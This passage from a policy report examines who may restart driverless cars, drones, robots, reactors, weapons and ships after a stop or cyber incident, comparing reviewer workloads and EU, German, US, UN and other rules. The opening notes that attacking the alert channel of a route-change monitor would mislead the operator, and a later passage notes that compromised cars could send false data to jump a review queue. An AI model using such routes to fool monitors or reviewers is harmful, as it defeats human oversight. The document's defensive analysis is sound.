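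The monitor caught the change of waypoints by comparing the commands that reached the autopilot with a log of the operator's keystrokes, and it raised an alert if the autopilot had received a new route that nobody had typed. The alerts reached the operator through a messaging program. Horowitz and colleagues were unsure whether this program was secure enough, and they warn that an attack on it would seriously compromise what the operator sees. The tests examined equipment, so they do not show how many operators would have been fooled, but they are a good reason to send the approver's evidence over a separate link.

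### Waymo's backlog in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had cars on the affected streets. Nobody had attacked the cars, but the Cyprus Mail describes videos of them stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks staff to confirm its choice before it proceeds. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power outage, and these requests rose sharply. A backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo does not report the number of requests or the length of the waits. Even if just one crossing in 20 had prompted a request, staff would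 have received more than 350.

Waymo says the scale of the outage and the number of dark traffic signals were the main causes of the gridlock. The company suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed operations a day later.

Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their communications, or their software might have rejected the remote staff's recommendations. The company might also have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests once they exceeded its capacity, which can cause much longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Waymo's mention of a backlog supports the idea that requests exceeded capacity, but does not show how well the company managed them. Smith also noticed that some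 cars were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive would then waste time, because a car with permission to move may still be stuck behind one without it.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and said they had worked during smaller outages. It responded to the backlog by giving the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Software now makes part of the decision, using information that staff would otherwise have had to supply. This could make the cars less safe if reviewers often stopped them from making mistakes, but Waymo's account doesn't include how often that happened. If reviewers almost always agreed with the car, the requests caused delay for very little benefit.

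California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the CPUC said in December that they were looking into the stoppage. The department was also preparing rules to ensure remote drivers meet high standards of safety, accountability and responsiveness. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told reporters that companies need backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University both want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman worried that an earthquake would have been much worse than a blackout.

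A cyber incident could create the same backlog, because many cars may stop at once, as they did in Wuhan, and each would need approval before moving.

### Eight hundred cars and twenty reviewers

In an invented example, a security alarm stops 800 driverless cars at once. Twenty reviewers can release them, and each case takes two minutes. Every reviewer has 40 cases, so the last car waits 80 minutes. The general formula is

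longest wait = number of cars × minutes per case ÷ number of reviewers.

The average wait is 41 minutes. Together, the cars spend almost 550 hours standing in the road.

| Arrangement | Last car released after | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, 2 minutes per car | 80 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 40 reviewers, 2 minutes per car | 40 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 160 reviewers, 2 minutes per car | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
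| 20 reviewers, 30 seconds per car | 20 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| One decision for the whole fleet after a 10-minute examination | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 20 cars reviewed and watched for 10 minutes, then one decision for the rest | 12 minutes | About 12 minutes |

Doubling the staff halves the longest wait, but cutting it to ten minutes takes eight times as many reviewers, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. An operator could train other employees to help in an emergency, but they would have even less practice than the regular reviewers.

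Faster reviews shorten the wait but let more compromised cars through. Suppose 16 of the 800 cars are still compromised, and a reviewer misses 10 per cent of them when taking two minutes per car but 40 per cent when taking 30 seconds. The faster review returns the last car to service an hour sooner and raises the expected number of compromised cars released from 1.6 to 6.4.

Reviewing the most urgent cars first gets them moving sooner without adding staff. If 40 of the cars are blocking junctions or ambulance routes, all 40 can move within four minutes, while the average wait for the others rises only from 41 to 43 minutes. Software has to do the sorting, because reviewers who spent 15 seconds judging each car's urgency would need ten minutes before they released any. The software should use traffic data or camera images from outside the cars, since a compromised car could send false data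 that puts it first in line for a hurried reviewer.

In an outage like San Francisco's, a car may need approval again at the next junction. Suppose each moving car reaches a dark signal every four minutes and asks for confirmation at one in ten. If all 800 cars were moving, they would send 20 requests a minute, but the reviewers can answer only ten. The queue grows until 400 cars are stopped and the other 400 send only ten requests a minute. Each request then takes about 40 minutes. If the cars ask at only one signal in 40, the reviewers can keep up, and about ten cars are stopped at any moment. Reducing unnecessary requests can therefore achieve more than hiring, which is a good argument for the change Waymo made.

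A single approval for the whole fleet is the fastest option that still involves a person. It suits an incident in which every car stopped for the same reason and runs the same software. But if the approver overlooks surviving malicious code, 800 compromised cars go back on the road. A second approver who works from different evidence would reduce this risk. If each approver misses 5 per cent of compromises and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.25 per cent.

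Another safeguard is to release a few cars first. In the last arrangement in the table, reviewers check 20 cars, watch them drive for ten minutes and then decide about the other 780. If the whole fleet is compromised and each car has a 20 per cent chance of visibly misbehaving in that time, there is about a 99 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 will do so. The test would miss dormant code, as would any watch period. This arrangement is more than an hour faster than reviewing every car but protects less well against a fault in a single vehicle.

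### Which approvals to give to people

The evidence favours human approval when a machine can wait safely, the incident is unusual and the approver has information from outside the machine. A grounded drone whose flight software may have changed fits this description. So does the decision to end a hold for a whole fleet, because a company makes it rarely and can bring in the kind of expert that the pilot at Creech wanted. A one-hour review for the whole fleet would keep every machine waiting for an hour, but spending an hour on each of the 800 cars would take the 20 reviewers 40 hours.

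People can also judge possible false alarms well when there are not too many alarms, as Gay's officers did. They are probably suited to choosing between several possible recoveries too, particularly when the choice depends on the mission's purpose, but this is based on the researchers' reasoning, not on a published comparison.

The evidence is against asking people to confirm hundreds of nearly identical decisions while vehicles block the road. Software should make those decisions under rules that engineers have tested, and staff can review a sample afterwards. People are also poorly suited to confirm a monitor's all-clear when that monitor is their only source of information, and their approval may make a release look safer than it is.

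The published results from these experiments don't show how many compromised machines people would return to service after a repair. An operator could measure this for its own staff by giving them recovery records from test machines, some clean and some deliberately left infected, and counting how many infected machines they release and how many clean ones they hold back. The operator should also run the automatic check on the same cases for comparison.

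## What laws and standards require before a restart

In some industries, the law determines who can restart a stopped system, so an operator may not be free to choose between human reviewers and software even after comparing them. Legislators wrote most of these rules for faults and accidents, and few cover a stop caused by an attacker.

### The EU's rule for driverless vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* is a binding law that lists what a driverless vehicle must do before its manufacturer can obtain EU type approval, the official confirmation that a design meets the rules. Under point 5.3 of Annex II, a vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after "self-checks of the ADS [automated driving system] or/and" an operator, on board or elsewhere, confirm that the cause of the stop is gone.

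The words "or/and" allow the manufacturer to require confirmation from the software, an operator, or both. The manufacturer makes this choice in the vehicle's safety concept, which the approval authority assesses. The rule includes operators only "if applicable", so a vehicle designed without one can release itself. A manufacturer could also let the software clear a blocked camera but require an operator after a braking fault.

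Point 2.1.5 similarly bars a vehicle from resuming normal operation after an accident until self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that it is in a safe operational state. This test differs from the one in point 5.3. If another car scrapes a driverless taxi and drives off, the cause of the stop is gone, but the taxi's steering may be damaged.

The accident rule might not have prevented the dragging in the Cruise collision. It requires a vehicle to aim for a minimal risk condition after an accident, as the Cruise car was doing when it pulled over. Confirmation is required only before the vehicle returns to normal operation.

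The regulation also allows an operator, before release, to ask a stopped vehicle to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, using whichever of its systems still work. At that speed, a car could travel 200 metres in two minutes. However, the operator is not allowed to drive it, so the move depends on the vehicle's own driving software, which is a poor thing to rely on if an attacker may have altered it.

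Point 8.1 requires protection from unauthorised access in accordance with UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor for, detect and respond to attacks on their vehicles, and to deal with threats within a reasonable time. It does not set conditions for an attacked vehicle to drive again or specify who decides.

This leaves a gap, because point 5.3 concerns the cause of the stop, which may not be the cause of the incident. Suppose an intruder in a taxi company's network cuts the connection to its cars, which makes them stop. Once the connection returns, a self-check can correctly confirm that the cause of the stop is gone, even though the intruder is still in the network.

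*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), a non-binding guidance document from the Commission's research centre, does not fill the gap. It deals mainly with testing and offers no guidance on the points about accidents, the minimal risk condition or cybersecurity. The assessment rules it quotes leave cyber threats to the analysis under Regulation 155. The same rules list the absence of the remote operator as an example of a situation that approval authorities can test, so an authority could ask what a stopped car does if the remote operator does not respond.

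The vehicle has to record when it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, when it reaches the minimal risk condition, and any request to or input from a remote operator. Each entry includes the time, the position, the software version and, where appropriate, the reason. The required entries include no separate one for leaving the minimal risk condition or for the result of the self-check. If the vehicle is wrongly allowed to resume driving, an investigator could see when it stopped and what software it was running, but might have to reconstruct why the self-check passed.

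### The March 2026 amendment

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules from 24 March 2026 but did not change Annex II, so the three points above still apply. It added requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h.

A valet-parking car may leave its minimal risk condition if someone switches it to manual mode and drives it. The valet-parking requirements apply in addition to Annex II, so manual driving appears to be another way to leave that condition rather than a replacement for the confirmation in point 5.3.

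If the car only appears to have left its permitted area, for example because of a temporary positioning error, it may continue as soon as it confirms that it is still inside. A short burst of counterfeit navigation signals could look the same as such an error. The amendment requires security for information that comes from outside the vehicle, but it sets no test for telling counterfeit signals from innocent errors.

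### Germany's technical supervisor

EU type approval covers a vehicle's design, while each member state regulates its use on the road. Germany used this power in 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act to require a technical supervisor for every driverless vehicle. The supervisor is a person who can switch off the driving function and approve certain manoeuvres.

A vehicle that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, must enter a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor data about the situation. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge the situation and if the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The Act sets no deadline in seconds.

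The supervisor does not have to approve ordinary driving. Whatever the supervisor decides, the vehicle must reject any manoeuvre that would endanger people and stay in, or return to, a minimal risk condition. This protects against a careless supervisor and, if the vehicle can still reject commands, against an intruder using the supervisor's account.

The EU regulation requires protection from unauthorised access. The German Act also requires the vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition if its radio link fails or someone gains unauthorised access to that link. A manufacturer that discovers tampering must immediately inform the Federal Motor Transport Authority and the responsible state authority, and start the necessary countermeasures. But the Act contains no separate test for when a vehicle may resume after unauthorised access. Its release procedure was designed for a vehicle that needs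 help with traffic. A supervisor can judge a traffic problem, such as a solid white line, from camera images much more easily than the state of the vehicle's software.

### Factory machines and nuclear reactors

Under the EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), a machine may start only when someone deliberately operates a control provided for that purpose. The same rule applies to a restart after a stoppage, "whatever the cause". Releasing an emergency stop button may make a restart possible but must not itself restart the machine. The regulation covers factory and warehouse robots but not aircraft or type-approved road vehicles. It applies from 20 January 2027, and the older Machinery Directive already contains much the same restart rule.

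A broad exception allows machines in automatic mode to restart without human intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. A warehouse robot that stopped because a box was in its way can therefore continue once the box is gone. The exception is harder to use after a cyber incident, because the manufacturer would need reason to believe that restarting an altered robot could not endanger anyone.

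Where the risks warrant it, the new regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Machines must collect evidence of interventions in their software, whether legitimate or not. A technician can use this evidence when deciding on a restart, but the regulation does not require anyone to examine it first.

The rules for US nuclear reactors come closest to a full release procedure. Safety limits are values set to protect the barriers around radioactive material. A reactor normally trips, meaning it shuts down rapidly and usually automatically, well before the plant exceeds one of these limits. If the plant does exceed one, federal regulations require the operator to shut the reactor down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and record the cause and the basis for its corrective action. The operator may not resume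 operation until the NRC authorises it.

After an ordinary reactor trip, the plant's own staff decide whether to restart. Current practice goes back to two failures at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey in February 1983. On 22 February the automatic shutdown failed, but an operator shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment, so the staff did not notice the failure and restarted the plant. Investigators discovered it only after the automatic shutdown failed again three days later.

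In response, the NRC's Generic Letter 83-28 asked all operators to describe how they review a trip before restarting. They had to give their criteria for a safe restart, say who had authority to approve it, and explain how they compared the event with the plant's expected behaviour. They also had to say when they would seek an independent assessment, for instance when nobody could positively identify the cause. The letter was not a regulation, but operators had to reply, and they built their procedures around it.

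Neither the regulation nor the letter provides for an automatic restart. In the first Salem review, people approved the restart without noticing that the safety system had failed, so requiring human approval is not enough.

US nuclear law has separate requirements for cyber incidents. Each plant's cybersecurity plan must explain how staff will detect and respond to attacks, limit their consequences, correct the exploited vulnerabilities and restore affected equipment. The requirement to correct vulnerabilities addresses reinfection, unlike point 5.3 of the EU's vehicle rules. However, the US regulation does not require plants to correct vulnerabilities before restoring equipment.

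### Weapons

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is an internal policy that binds the department. It requires developers to test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to show that they can complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or seek further operator input before continuing.

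The rule therefore allows a weapon to stop automatically or a human to decide, but the weapon may not continue automatically outside its limits. The directive requires a senior review of autonomous weapons but exempts some, including operator-supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against attacks that are too fast or too numerous. The exemption covers only the review, so these weapons must still stay within their limits.

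The directive lists enemy cyberattacks, jamming and spoofing among the possible causes of failure, alongside software errors and human mistakes, so it has no separate restart procedure for cyber incidents. Developers who change a weapon after its operational testing must verify it again, including by testing that the new software has not weakened critical safety features. This would also apply to repairs after an attack, and a repair that fixed the damage could still fail verification if it weakened a safety feature.

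### New international rules for vehicles and ships

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. One of them, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object.

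A guidance document will accompany the regulation. In *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a proposal about vehicles that drive without a person ready to take over. After a collision, someone may need to move such a vehicle before anyone can verify the state of its driving system, and according to the proposal, the regulation makes an exception for this. A suitable user could take control, or a road safety agent could drive the vehicle manually. The exception is sensible for a car that blocks an ambulance, but the person moving it may not know whether its brakes and steering still work correctly.

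According to another proposal, the regulation sets out when a vehicle must reach a stopped condition, but not how it gets there or exactly what the final state is. GlobalAutoRegs gives the expected result as a full stop with the parking brake on. In a third proposal, remote intervention supports decisions such as choosing a manoeuvre while the system continues to drive, much as in the EU (GlobalAutoRegs). None of these summaries mentions a deadline for a remote operator to respond.

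According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the regulation relies more on safety management, in-service monitoring and a safety case (a structured argument that a vehicle is safe) than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer would probably have to justify its restart conditions in that safety case. *The UN GTR for ADS*, from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the new rules as consistent with Regulation 155 on cybersecurity. If so, they probably leave the same gap as the EU regulation.

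China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721, four months after the Wuhan outage. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, in cars that require a person ready to take over, the system can be reactivated after an emergency stop only once someone has restarted the powertrain. The standard doesn't require that person to check the system, and malicious code in permanent storage would survive the restart. The summary gives no such restart condition for cars that don't need anyone to take over, which include most driverless taxis.

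The International Maritime Organization (IMO) planned to adopt a voluntary code on autonomous ships in May 2026 and to have a mandatory version in force in January 2032. Under published drafts, a human master remains responsible for every ship but may work ashore. When a ship can no longer stay within its operational envelope, the conditions it was designed for, it goes into a prepared fallback state, such as holding its position.

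The drafts set goals and leave many details to each ship's own documents, so the time an operator has to respond depends on the ship and the waters. The IMO separately expects shipping companies to cover cyber risks in their safety management systems, and its guidelines recommend planning how to restore affected systems. The guidelines do not name a person who must approve the restart.

### California's rules for companies

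California regulates driverless-car manufacturers more closely than it regulates the restart of individual cars. Manufacturers must certify that their vehicles meet current industry standards for defending against, detecting and responding to cyberattacks. Within the terms of its permit, the manufacturer decides how to return an individual car to service.

The response times in the 2026 rules concern emergencies. A company must answer calls from police and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. If officials tell the company to keep its cars out of an area, it has two minutes to direct the fleet to leave or avoid it. Neither deadline covers a car's own request for confirmation, the kind of request that caused Waymo's backlog in San Francisco.

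If the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspends a company's permit, the company cannot resume the operations it covers until the DMV reinstates it. After the Cruise collision, the DMV said it would reinstate the permits only when the company had met its requirements. The 2026 rules also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, operating area or speed without suspending the whole permit. Such restrictions could support a staged return after a cyber incident, with the DMV rather than the company deciding when to lift them.

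### The rules side by side

| System and status of the rule | Trigger for the hold | Who may release | Evidence required | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU driverless vehicles (binding) | Failure, edge of operating conditions, or accident | The vehicle's software, an operator or both | Cause of the stop gone; safe operational state after an accident | Stops, faults and operator inputs, with time, place and software version |
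| German driverless vehicles (binding) | Traffic rule in the way, fault, or lost or intruded-upon radio link | Technical supervisor, for a manoeuvre outside the traffic rules | Data that allow a judgement, and no danger to traffic | Times of releases, software status and outside commands |
| EU machinery (applies from January 2027) | Any stoppage | A person using a control, or the machine itself in automatic mode | No hazardous situation from an automatic restart | Interventions in software |
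| US reactor after exceeding a safety limit (binding) | Safety limit exceeded | NRC | Review of cause and corrective action | Results of the review |
| US reactor after an ordinary trip (plant procedures based on NRC guidance) | Reactor trip | Authorised plant staff | Comparison with expected behaviour; independent assessment in unclear cases | Trip review and plant data |
| US weapons (internal policy) | Engagement cannot stay within its limits | Operator | Further operator input | Results of tests after software changes |
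| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Collision or other need to stop | Not specified in the guidance summaries | State of the driving system verified after a collision, with an exception for moving the vehicle | Data on safety-related events |
| Autonomous ships (voluntary IMO code) | Ship cannot stay within its operational envelope | Human master remains responsible | Set largely by the ship's own documents | Ship's logs and, on larger ships, voyage data |
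| California driverless vehicles (binding) | Company's own stop, or suspended permit | Company; DMV after a suspension | Permit terms; DMV's requirements after a suspension | Company reports to the DMV |

### Who is responsible for a wrong release

When a vehicle clears itself to restart under the EU rule, most of the responsibility lies with its manufacturer, which designed the self-check and declared the system free of unreasonable risk. The approval authority accepted the design but may never have examined the self-check that failed, because it assesses the safety concept through spot checks under a rule that Ciuffo and colleagues quote.

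Responsibility is more divided when a remote operator confirms that the cause is gone. The operator judges this from cameras and data that the manufacturer provided. The transport company may have trained the operator and decided how many cars each operator handles. The manufacturer has to write a manual with instructions for the operator and the company, but the regulation has no rule for dividing the blame if a confirmation is wrong.

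A paper on remote intervention from the French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate, DGITM (2024), distinguishes the operator who intervenes from a supervisor responsible for checking that operators follow the procedures. The supervisor could notice operators approving every request within seconds, which an operator working through a queue might not recognise as a problem.

For valet parking, the EU amendment makes the manufacturer solely responsible for meeting the technical requirements, whoever runs the car park. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper must make sure that someone performs the supervisor's duties and must have insurance that covers the supervisor. The keeper is also liable for injuries the vehicle causes, generally without the victim having to prove fault.

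The rules for reactors, weapons and ships place a heavier responsibility on the approver. A reactor's operator remains responsible for safety even when the NRC has authorised the restart. Directive 3000.09 requires those who authorise or operate a weapon to use appropriate care and obey the law of war. A ship's master cannot hand responsibility to the software. These rules make clear who must answer for a decision, but a compromised weapon or ship may not give that person reliable evidence.

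The EU's new Product Liability Directive will add to manufacturers' responsibility for products they place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes cybersecurity a factor in whether a product is defective. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to an injured person merely because a hacker also contributed to the harm. If the check that clears a system to restart is defective, the manufacturer could therefore face a claim even if an attacker deliberately exploited the defect.

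Few of the restart provisions require evidence from outside the suspect system. The vehicle rules apply to one vehicle at a time, and point 5.3 does not establish whether a single confirmation would be enough for an operator to release 800 cars.

The rules also leave disagreements about restarting unresolved. Suppose a driverless taxi passes its self-check, but the transport company's security staff believe an intruder is still in the network. If the manufacturer chose to rely on self-checks alone, point 5.3 allows the car to leave its minimal risk condition. The company can keep it off the road only if the manual, its contract or the vehicle's controls provide a way.
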